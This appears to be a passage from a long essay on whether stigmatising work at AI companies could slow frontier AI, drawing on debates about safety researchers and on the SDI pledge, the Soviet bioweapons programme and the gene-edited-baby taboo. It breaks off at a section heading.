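Carlsmith took some precautions of this kind before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the fullest defence of such a choice, describes precautions that include the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about work done there, and finances that would make it easy to leave. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because a frontier company can set an example in testing for danger and can support regulation. But even at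 a harmful company, a person might do good by working on safety. Carlsmith also points out that many plans for a slowdown are meant to buy time for this research.

In the post, Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, that its pay and culture may distort their judgement, and that each new arrival lends it some credibility. He was not sure that the decision was right.

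Elmore's public comment was "Sellout". *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her in the magazine Foom, reports that its interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and began to wonder whether this was too forgiving. Carlsmith took the job anyway. This is one case, but it suggests that shaming may affect its target less than it affects bystanders who have yet to choose.

There is some evidence for Elmore's claim about silence. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind asked in November 2026 to be released from secrecy agreements. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear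 of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in the company. The survey is weak evidence because an agency ran it and published it on its own blog. If the result is roughly right, employees already face a stigma, but for raising concerns.

Bagiński and Buteau propose a middle course between quitting and staying silent, in which people who fear extinction from AI publicly call for a ban on artificial general intelligence, and those with influence inside AI companies press for the right to do so without retaliation. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* refused to call for a ban because it seemed politically hopeless and other policies seemed more likely to pass. The commenter also doubted that making AI safe was so hard that every plan without a ban must fail. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will not agree on when working on it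 becomes shameful.

### Who leaves first

Opponents of stigma worry most that it will make the wrong employees quit. Those who already fear AI are the easiest to persuade that their work is wrong, so they would leave first and the careless would stay. Forum writers call this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

Suppose the leading companies employ 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are seriously worried about AI, and a campaign persuades half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others to leave. The companies would lose 180 people, and the worried share of those who remain would fall from 20% to 12%. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, losing 18% of researchers would delay progress by about two and a half weeks. If the companies then filled every post with people who were not worried, the delay would disappear and the worried share would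 fall to 10%.

Whether it matters that stigma could drive worried staff out of AI companies depends on what those staff achieve there. Elmore thinks they achieve almost nothing, because the companies pursue their own plans whoever works there, and she regards OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams as proof that it could do without them. Rogero adds that many of OpenAI's most safety-minded employees left after failing to change it. But former OpenAI employees helped to expose agreements that stopped leavers from criticising the company, which outsiders could not have done. A research cap would also depend on employees willing to expose false reports, so driving out the careful ones could weaken the cap.

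The objection is strongest when the disapproval comes from people who worry about AI risk, since their opinion matters most to those who share the worry. Disapproval from the general public would instead drive out people who care what others think, who are not necessarily the careful ones, and deter students who have never thought about AI risk. But Miller's own account suggests that the effect would fade. He notes that researchers in long-stigmatised fields such as behaviour genetics tend to be disagreeable and hard to intimidate, because others stay away. Frontier AI might end up with similar researchers after a first wave of departures.

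### Who takes the vacated jobs

A resignation doesn't slow AI if the company hires someone just as good. Jason asked Elmore whether replacements might even make the companies worse. She expected almost no change at the companies, and thought the benefit would come from a safety movement that was free to speak. This answers the objection, but it means giving up the claim that quitting slows AI directly.

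High pay suggests that replacements are imperfect, since a company has little reason to pay someone millions if an equally good candidate is available. If the company hires from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, and so on until a post stays empty or goes to someone who would not otherwise have got into the field. So the field loses roughly the difference between what the person who leaves and that last hire would contribute. This loss could be large for an outstanding researcher, but it is probably small for a typical engineer in a field with many applicants. It would be larger if the stigma also discouraged applicants. AI agents, which cannot be shamed, will also increasingly take over the vacated work.

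People use the same objection to justify joining a company, reasoning that someone less careful would otherwise get the job. Rogero replies that this argument works only if the person is easy to replace in making AI more capable, hard to replace in making it safer, and unable to do anything more useful elsewhere. The first two conditions can both be true of a specialist in AI safety but are less plausible for a general software engineer.

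### How strong the stigma would have to be

One critic of Miller's essay argued that mild disapproval does little when there is money to be made, as with pornography. The critic thought a stigma could stop AI only if it were as strong as the one against incest, so that researchers could hardly find anyone willing to discuss the work. A weaker stigma would leave decisions about AI to people who are comfortable working in secret.

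Miller replied that a few people can make pornography with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, whereas frontier AI needs huge investment, skilled teams and data centres. A frontier AI company therefore relies on many partners who might refuse to deal with it. This is a good reply as long as frontier AI stays expensive, but better algorithms will gradually let smaller groups do the same work.

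How strong the stigma must be also depends on the decision. A student with several good options might avoid AI because a friend mildly disapproves, while an employee waiting for valuable shares would need much stronger disapproval to leave. Another reader of Miller's essay thought that moral concern was already slowing AI, because many talented people who fear extinction had stayed out of capabilities work. If so, mild stigma does work, but so far it has mainly influenced cautious people.

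Pay and the company of like-minded people offset outside disapproval. Miller admits that campaigners cannot take away AI developers' salaries or shares, and hopes to take away their prestige instead. In the discussion under his speech, a critic replied that AI developers spend their time with one another and with other technology enthusiasts. The critic preferred a boycott, since far more people use the companies' products than know anyone who builds AI. Miller thought a boycott would be impossible to organise, because hundreds of millions of people would have to give up services such as Gmail.

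The peer group may be less united than this suggests. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described the people building frontier AI as a fractured set of subcultures with very different motives. Disapproval from someone inside those circles, such as a former colleague, might influence them where a stranger's would not. But many of the colleagues best placed to express it are people Elmore and Rogero want to see quit.

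### Whether hostility backfires

Shame can make people defend themselves instead of changing their minds. After Miller urged others in a LessWrong discussion to call AI developers evil, some participants brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. A safety researcher at OpenAI replied that such comparisons were abhorrent and did not make him want to deal with the people making them. He doubted the tactic would work any better than the similar one animal-rights campaigners use against meat-eaters.

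Miller answers that safety advocates have spent a decade talking politely with AI developers and taking jobs alongside them, yet development has only accelerated. He would also let ostracised people back in if they exposed their employers and joined the campaign. Politeness has failed to stop the race, but that does not show that insults would have done better.

Some critics would keep up the pressure by calling the work an atrocity, or a company's goal evil, without calling each employee evil. People can stop doing a job, but they have little reason to listen to someone who has already judged their character. This approach seems better suited to making employees quit, but it gives outsiders less reason to shun them, and Miller is counting on outsiders to do so.

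Accusations also affect the accuser's reputation. When a small group calls respected people evil, bystanders may well decide that the group is the unreasonable side. Miller thinks that most people already share his fears, which opinion polls could check, and that they only need to learn they are the majority. But much of the public's reason to take the risk of extinction seriously comes from the AI industry. In 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. A campaign that taught people to distrust everyone in the industry could weaken that warning too.

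### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test several of these claims fairly cheaply, and AI companies already hold some of the necessary data.

| Claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The most careful staff leave first | Compare what leavers and stayers said about AI risk in earlier staff surveys |
| Companies easily replace those who leave | Measure how long posts stay empty and how teams perform afterwards |
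| Mild disapproval deters recruits | Tell randomly chosen students what the public thinks of AI work, then track where they apply |
| Pay outweighs disapproval | Offer engineers hypothetical jobs that differ in salary and reputation |
| Jobs at AI companies silence people | Compare the same people's public statements before, during and after employment |
| Insults harden their targets | Show staff criticism of their work or of their character, then ask whether they would meet the critics |

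Small experiments would reveal less about a stigma strong enough to drive most researchers out of a field, because its force comes from nearly everyone taking part. The best evidence about such a stigma comes from other fields where scientists faced widespread condemnation. No data can determine how much blame a safety researcher at Anthropic bears for what the company builds.

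## Two weapons programmes that scientists condemned

Two Cold War weapons programmes show how scientists' disapproval affects large government-funded projects. Thousands of physicists and engineers publicly refused to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

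### The pledge against Star Wars

President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, when he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics named it Star Wars because many of the designs put lasers and interceptors in space. It began as a research programme, and its managers wanted universities to take part. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that James Ionson, who ran the SDI office that funded universities, told researchers in March 1985 that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and make Congress more generous. MIT's president, Paul Gray, replied that nobody would use the university in this way, though its staff remained free to accept the money.

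In June 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two young physicists at Cornell, began circulating a petition against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) among the faculty, as Physics Today reported at the time. John Kogut and Michael Weissman led a similar effort at the University of Illinois. Signers of the resulting pledge, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, called SDI ill conceived and dangerous. They argued that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to a scientifically dubious programme and help it win support in Congress. They promised not to seek or accept SDI money, and hoped to turn the public and Congress against the programme.

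By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The total later reached nearly 7,000, according to Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. More than 500 British scientists signed a similar pledge, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

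Physicists generally disliked SDI, but many accepted the research. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. According to Physics Today, respondents thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it.

The pledge also put fairly gentle pressure on people who wanted the money. Some opponents at Cornell had hoped to ban SDI research from the campus, but they backed off, and a university vice-president told Physics Today that researchers who wanted to do the work faced no real threat. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution in pressuring colleagues. James Melcher, who circulated the pledge among MIT's engineers, noticed that people avoided talking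 about SDI, much as they would avoid a disgusting subject. This was far milder than the ostracism Miller wants for AI developers.

### Who took the money

In early 1986 researchers sent the SDI office 3,000 basic research proposals that it had not asked for, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, and it had money for only a tenth of them. The office could therefore have spent all the money even if nine in ten applicants had withdrawn, though it would have had less choice. Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

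The pledge was also least popular in the fields where the programme most needed people. Ionson said that the vast majority of signers worked in fields irrelevant to SDI. He had an obvious reason to play down the pledge, but reporting in Physics Today partly supports him. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985. In Cornell's electrical engineering department, between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, and specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams were the most likely to take part.

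J. R. Shealy, an engineer at Cornell, used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals (Charles, *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*). An engineer like Shealy had much more to lose by signing the pledge than a physicist who would never have applied for SDI money. Some signers also expected to be harmed. A Princeton professor quoted in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985) thought turning down the money would probably hurt individual researchers, and a colleague added that other funds were getting scarce. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he did not much want to fund outspoken critics of the department's aims, even for basic research.

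Most of the money went to organisations that the pledge barely affected. United Nations University's *The case of the US Strategic Defence Initiative* lists the top 20 contractors from 1983 to 1986, which together received 74% of the spending. Lockheed came first with 9.8%, followed by General Motors with 8.4%. Livermore, Los Alamos and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which universities ran for the government, received 13.5% between them. Their staff rarely chose who funded their work, so for some, signing would have meant promising to resign. About 1,600 researchers at government and industrial laboratories instead asked Congress to reduce SDI's funding.

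The SDI office that funded universities and small firms had $28 million in 1985 and expected $111 million in 1986, according to the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. That was about 2% of SDI's budget in the first year and 4% in the second. Even if every academic in the country had signed the pledge, the programme could have spent nearly all its money.

SDI did lose some people who were hard to replace. Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that inspired SDI, resigned from Livermore, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. The computer scientist David Parnas left a $1,000-a-day advisory panel after concluding that nobody could build a trustworthy shield. Roy Woodruff, who had managed the X-ray laser programme at Livermore, left his post because colleagues were giving the White House over-optimistic accounts of the results.

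Parnas and Woodruff both left over whether claims about what the technology could do were honest, which fits the fear that the most careful people leave first. Ionson said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Nobody tested his claim, but it is doubtful for a programme that depended on inventing new kinds of weapon.

### What happened to the budget

SDI grew out of older missile-defence projects that received $1.0 billion in 1984. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives the later figures in billions of dollars. An American fiscal year starts the previous October, so Congress normally settles each budget several months before the year it is named after.

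| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation by Congress | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

Spending nearly tripled in the five years after the pledge began. Every year Congress gave the president less than he asked for, but it had started doing so before the pledge. It granted 76% of the money requested for 1985 and 1986 combined, and 68% for 1987 and 1988. If Congress had kept to 76%, the programme would have received about $800 million (12%) more over those last two years.

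The pledge probably doesn't account for all of that $800 million, because other things had changed too. A law passed in 1985 set ceilings on the federal deficit, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) links the severe cuts in SDI's funding to the effort to meet them. Congress also blocked money for tests that broke the traditional reading of a 1972 missile defence treaty with the Soviet Union. In early 1987 the administration still planned to ask for $9.8 billion for 1992, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Congress appropriated $4.1 billion for that year, but by then the Cold War was over. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed and downgraded the programme, which had cost about $30 billion.

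Technical doubts did much of the damage to SDI. In 1985 Congress's technology advisers concluded that a shield for nearly all American cities did not appear feasible against an unrestrained Soviet attack. Two years later the American Physical Society published a study of lasers and other beam weapons that challenged several of SDI's basic assumptions, according to Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. The study estimated that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work. In January 1987 Physics Today's *SDI* had already described the programme as losing momentum over questions about what was affordable and possible.

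The pledge is hard to separate from these doubts because many people signed it on technical grounds. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel prizewinner and signatory, thought the idea of a perfect shield offended physicists' scientific judgement more than their morals. The signatures showed Congress how widely physicists shared that judgement. SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, admitted in 1986 that the campaign was "having a lot of impact", but a year later his office said it had had none. Congressional aides thought the pledge had helped, but could not separate its influence from that of the many other scientific criticisms.

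Historians have not settled the question either. *They Called It Star Wars* mentions ridicule from academics but does not include the pledge in its account of the programme's decline. It also warns that much of the writing about SDI is partisan interpretation. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott as a social movement, focuses more on the boycott's effect on universities. It argues that the boycotters strengthened their challenge to military research on campus by mixing scientific and political language, while still presenting themselves in ways that suited existing institutions.

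The disapproval never spread far beyond the scientists. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought that a Star Wars system could work, and 58% still thought so in November. Public approval of SDI rose to 73% after Reagan refused to restrict it at a summit with the Soviet leader in October 1986. At a conference of nearly 300 peace activists in Texas, Gronlund found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott. Contractors therefore had little reason to fear for their reputations. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* reported that their political committees had given lawmakers $6 million. Miller's mechanism also requires investors and suppliers to shun the work, but here they competed for it.

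### A biological weapons programme behind a treaty

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a much larger one. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Soviet programme expanding massively at that time and becoming by far the largest of its kind in history.

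The best-known estimates of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. This supposedly civilian drug-making organisation was the largest known part of the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives his figures.

| Organisation | People working on biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
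| Ministry of Defence | About 15,000, at five institutes |
| Ministry of Agriculture | About 10,000, on weapons against crops and livestock |
| All organisations, including the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Health | About 70,000 |

The work took place at 47 sites outside the five military institutes. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These totals are uncertain because they depend heavily on one defector's account. Zilinskas has pointed out that insiders described only the ostensibly civilian part, and that the Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. The relevant Soviet documents are still secret.

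Scientists helped bring the programme about. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and leading biologists wanted to catch up in the new field of genetic engineering. Zilinskas says they played "the military card", using the promise of better weapons to get the state to pay for the science. One of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the country needed biological weapons. Shealy's crystals at Cornell are a much more innocent case of a scientist getting money for interesting work from whoever is offering it.

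### How secrecy replaced reputation

People can only shun a scientist for work they know about. The Soviet state hid some of its biological weapons work in a second network of institutes, which it built alongside its military laboratories. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, civilian authorities formally ran these institutes, and they did some civilian research, which gave cover for the weapons work. Neighbours and foreign colleagues saw the people who worked there as biologists in the drug industry.

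An earlier generation of Soviet weapons scientists had much less choice. In the late 1930s Stalin's secret police arrested many microbiologists to get their expertise cheaply, and let them do research as prisoners. Zilinskas reports that some willingly carried on at the same institutions after their release. Staff at one laboratory of the period, in a former monastery, lived in monks' cells and needed special permission to leave the grounds.

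By the 1970s the programme could recruit young scientists and doctors without imprisoning them. Alibek, who joined in 1975 after medical school, later recalled a KGB officer telling him that the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, but that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. A recruit who believed this could see the work as defending the country against an enemy doing the same work.

Most recruits also knew only part of what they were helping to build. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and its scientists learned much of what they knew from military colleagues in relaxed moments. People can accept a project more easily when they see only their own laboratory's share of it.

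Secrecy prevented the scientists from publishing their weapons work, and scientists normally build a reputation by publishing. The state could offer them academic degrees, military rank and a chance to work on genetic engineering instead. A story in Issues in Science and Technology, taken from a former institute director's memoir, suggests that these rewards mattered enough for one scientist to take a great risk. In 1984 a scientist called Anisimov, who had developed a new strain of tularemia bacteria at a military laboratory, moved to Biopreparat and took a stolen sample with him because he wanted a doctorate for the work. Tests identified the strain, and senior officials reportedly covered up the theft.

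The programme also produced results despite its lack of public standing. Military scientists studied about 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen. By 1987 Biopreparat's plants could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to. Open science might have produced better work, since outsiders would have found mistakes, but the secret work was good enough to be very dangerous.

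### Exposure and collapse

Foreigners had some warning of the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and many outsiders gave them the benefit of the doubt. As late as 1988, some American campaigners against biological weapons research suspected that Washington's accusations were mainly an excuse to spend more on its own programme. Inspired by the Star Wars boycott, they had started a pledge against biological and chemical weapons research, which several hundred people signed in its first two months. The pledge put pressure on the United States, where scientists could see the research and refuse to do it, but the largest violator of the treaty banning biological weapons was the Soviet Union.

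The first important defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat biologist who fled to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered its end. Alibek defected to the United States later that year.

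Biopreparat had kept its secret for 15 years, which counts against Miller's argument that a large project employs too many people to stay hidden from a hostile society. But Soviet society was not hostile to the programme, because it did not know about it, and the state controlled the press and foreign travel. A secret project in a freer country would probably leak sooner. The Soviet case also shows how much one insider can reveal, which is why some plans for limiting AI rely on whistleblowers.

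Lost funding drove staff out of the institutes much faster than disgrace had. Yeltsin's order and Russia's economic crisis cut the institutes' budgets, and thousands of employees stopped receiving pay. A leading institute at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, but only 28% of its scientists with doctorates. Some directors protected their best people by dismissing junior ones.

Governments then competed for the scientists who remained. Senior scientists earned about $100 a month, when they were paid. Iran reportedly offered some of them as much as $5,000. Most refused, though Russian scientists said that at least five of their colleagues had gone. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the lack of a mass exodus partly to reluctance to leave family and friends. A research centre in Moscow funded by the United States and other governments paid former weapons scientists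 $400 to $700 a month for peaceful work, and by 1999 it supported 1,055 biologists. Many of them had little other income, so their choice is weak evidence of how highly paid AI researchers would respond. It does suggest that scientists leave a condemned field more readily if someone pays them to do other research in their speciality.

### The two programmes compared

| | Strategic Defense Initiative | Soviet biological weapons |
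|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Thousands refused publicly, but the office had ten times as many proposals as it could fund | Institutes looked civilian, and recruits learned only part of the purpose |
| Quality of staff | Some leading scientists left or stayed away, while laboratories and defence firms did most of the work | Leading biologists sought the work in order to do genetic engineering |
| Publication | Most university research was open | Weapons research was secret, and degrees and rank took the place of public credit |
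| Money | Congress voted on it every year and always gave less than requested | The leadership decided in private |
| Secrecy | Critics could examine the programme's goals and claims | Foreign governments learned its true size only from defectors |

Scientists' disapproval had its best chance of slowing SDI in Congress, where legislators who already had doubts about the cost could cite thousands of physicists who doubted the science. Soviet scientists had no such body to persuade, and anyone who objected in public risked prison. Even in the United States, disapproval may have led only to a modest cut in a growing budget.

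The two programmes probably ended differently more because of technical difficulty than because of scientists' disapproval. SDI never produced the shield that Reagan had described, however much money it received. Biological weapons were much easier to make, so a determined government that ignored the treaty was able to get them. If the shield had been as feasible as anthrax weapons, the physicists who signed because they thought it could not work would have had no reason to refuse.

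Opponents of frontier AI, unlike those of SDI, mostly fear that it will work too well. They cannot rely on scientists' contempt for a bad idea, which gave the pledge much of its strength. Andy Ruina, a Cornell engineer who refused all military money, saw this weakness at the time. He pointed out that plenty of weapons do work, and thought this was an even better reason not to build them. Far fewer of his colleagues took that position.

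AI companies currently resemble SDI more than Biopreparat, since they recruit openly and depend on outside money. Strong stigma could change that by giving them, or a government that took over their work, a reason to hide it. The Soviet Union disguised Biopreparat as a civilian organisation, which suggests how this might happen, though nobody can show that the treaty caused the disguise while the records remain closed. A secret national AI project could offer its staff a patriotic purpose and the admiration of colleagues, and their friends would not know enough about the work to disapprove of it.

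Equipment for frontier AI would be harder to hide than equipment for biological weapons. A plant for growing bacteria can pass for a vaccine factory or an animal-feed plant, as Iraq's did before 1991, but a frontier data centre needs so much electricity that satellites and power companies would detect it. Inspectors would still find it hard to tell what the data centre was being used for, much as they would at a fermentation plant, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model.

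## Human cloning and gene-edited babies as a stigmatised field

No government has sought human cloning or gene-edited babies the way governments sought the missile shield and biological weapons. Scientists who objected to those weapons programmes were working against their own state. Scientists condemned both cloning and gene-edited babies, and most governments agreed. The resulting taboo is the best-known case of researchers making a line of work disreputable among themselves.

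### Two forbidden procedures

Reproductive cloning means making a baby with the same DNA as someone who already exists. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the person to be copied, then transfers the resulting embryo to a womb. A team in Scotland made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes this from germline editing, which makes the same changes but keeps the embryos in the laboratory. Somatic editing changes other cells in a living patient, whose children do not inherit the change. Doctors already use it to treat sickle cell disease.

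The usual tool for editing genes is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair the cut. It was developed in 2012 and is cheap and fairly simple to use. Fertility clinics already create embryos and transfer them to patients, so a few people with access to a clinic can attempt to make a gene-edited baby. Junjiu Huang, the first scientist to report editing human embryos, was almost unknown when he did so in 2015. The work was so easy that anyone could have been first, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018). Cloning is harder. Scientists in Shanghai cloned the first monkeys by a method similar to the one used for Dolly the sheep, but more than 20 years later.

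### How the norm formed

The taboo on human cloning formed quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks of the announcement of Dolly in 1997, and a European treaty banned the practice the next year. China's 2003 guidelines on embryo research also prohibited it. The United States Congress debated a ban in the early 2000s but did not enact one.

Huang's experiment forced scientists to decide what they thought about editing human embryos. He used embryos that hospitals had discarded because they could not develop into babies, but *Nature* and *Science* still rejected the paper, and it came out in an obscure journal in Beijing. The same year Edward Lanphier, who chaired a gene-therapy company, and several colleagues published an appeal titled "Don't edit the human germ line". Companies that edit patients' non-reproductive cells have a commercial reason to keep their work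 separate from designer babies.

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that clinical use of heritable gene editing would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much American medical research, does not fund embryo editing, and China's main science fund does not pay for heritable editing. US federal law bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve human trials, from accepting an application for a trial of heritable editing, though privately funded laboratory work is legal, as Jewish World Review reports. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it.

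The norm was conditional, however. In 2017 the American national academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, under strict oversight. He Jiankui, the scientist who broke the norm a year later, cited that report as support, according to Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*

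### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist and entrepreneur at a university in Shenzhen, with stakes in at least seven biotechnology companies. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the case. He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in human embryos. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. By his own account, his team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 embryos in six attempts at implantation before one woman became pregnant with twins. The twin girls were born in 2018, and another woman later gave birth to a third gene-edited child.

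The experiment had little medical purpose because the team also washed the father's sperm, which is enough to prevent him from passing on HIV. Neither twin had the exact deletion that He Jiankui wanted, and Chen and colleagues report unintended changes elsewhere in the twins' DNA.

The team forged ethics papers to hide the work. Chinese rules bar people with HIV from fertility treatment, so healthy people took the blood tests in place of the couples. The consent form called the project AIDS vaccine research. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* adds that many of the technicians and obstetricians probably did not know what they were helping with, like recruits to the Soviet weapons institutes.

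Cohen (2019), in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’*, reports that a publicist hired by He Jiankui listed about 60 people outside the project who knew of or suspected the experiment before the news broke. None of them went public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some later said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. Chen and colleagues point out that an informer risked being seen as a troublemaker, that scientists expect colleagues to keep their letters private, and that there was no obvious body to tell about an experiment abroad. They think an earlier disclosure could have prevented at least the third child's conception.

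This silence fits poorly with Miller's expectation that colleagues will report people who do stigmatised work. Nearly everyone in the field disapproved of making gene-edited babies, yet the people who knew seem to have found exposing a colleague more uncomfortable than staying quiet.

He Jiankui announced the births on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, and the response was fast. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article celebrating a historic breakthrough, then deleted it as condemnation spread. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports that more than 100 Chinese scientists denounced the experiment within a day or so, and that the government ordered the work to stop on 29 November. By late January his university had fired him.

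China had no law specifically against what He Jiankui had done. The 2003 guidelines forbade implanting an edited embryo but carried no penalty. In December 2019 a court instead convicted him and two associates of practising medicine illegally. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a 3 million yuan fine, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. One associate received two years, and the other a suspended sentence. A year later China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

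After his release from prison, He Jiankui went back to embryo editing, and in June 2025 he was planning a laboratory in Austin, Texas. In January 2026 he said that all three gene-edited children were healthy. *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来* (莫, 2026) reports that no independent body has examined them.

### New companies in 2025 and 2026

The taboo on laboratory work has largely disappeared. Within five years of Huang's paper, scientists had published more than ten others on editing human embryos, and the subject was no longer controversial in many countries. The taboo on births from edited embryos has softened too, at least in wording. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". China's 2024 guidelines still call clinical research irresponsible, though Zou and colleagues find their tone more favourable to innovation.

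In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie was the first to publicly announce a company for this purpose, according to NPR (2025). Several others were active by then or soon after. Most of the details below come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

| Company | Backing | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Raised some money but could not raise more | Closed in late 2025 |
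| Manhattan Genomics | Undisclosed investors, who got their money back | Closed after its founders disagreed about where to operate |
| Preventive | Nearly $30 million, from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong | Promises to establish safety before selling anything |
| Nucleus Genomics | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund | Sells embryo screening and funds editing research at Columbia University |
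| Origin Genomics | Tie's second company in the field | Testing its methods on cells |

Private money pays for work that public funders refuse to support, and it has attracted people whose reputations could suffer. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, studied under Jennifer Doudna, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Doudna shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR and argued in 2015 that editing the human germline would do more harm than good. Manhattan Genomics had recruited a prominent fertility doctor and a pioneer of embryos with DNA from three people. In a 2026 article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a columnist described starting to hear from scientists who privately favoured embryo editing, most of whom were too timid to say so in public. If there are many such scientists, the field's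 apparent agreement against embryo editing could weaken quickly once a few respected people speak up.

But funding is still scarce. Bootstrap Bio's founder, Chase Denecke, said that few venture capitalists understood the technology or how to make a business of it. Will Harborne, an investor at LongGame Ventures, said the firm was unwilling to invest for now because of ethical problems.

The new companies also prompted a new call for restraint in 2025, when three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing. They cited safety, the lack of medical need and the social risks, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov, who thinks many of the start-ups really want to make "improved" babies, has concluded with regret that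 nobody can stop them. In Kleeman's (2026) interview, *‘There is no way to stop this’*, Tie agrees but does not share his regret.

### How much delay the taboo caused

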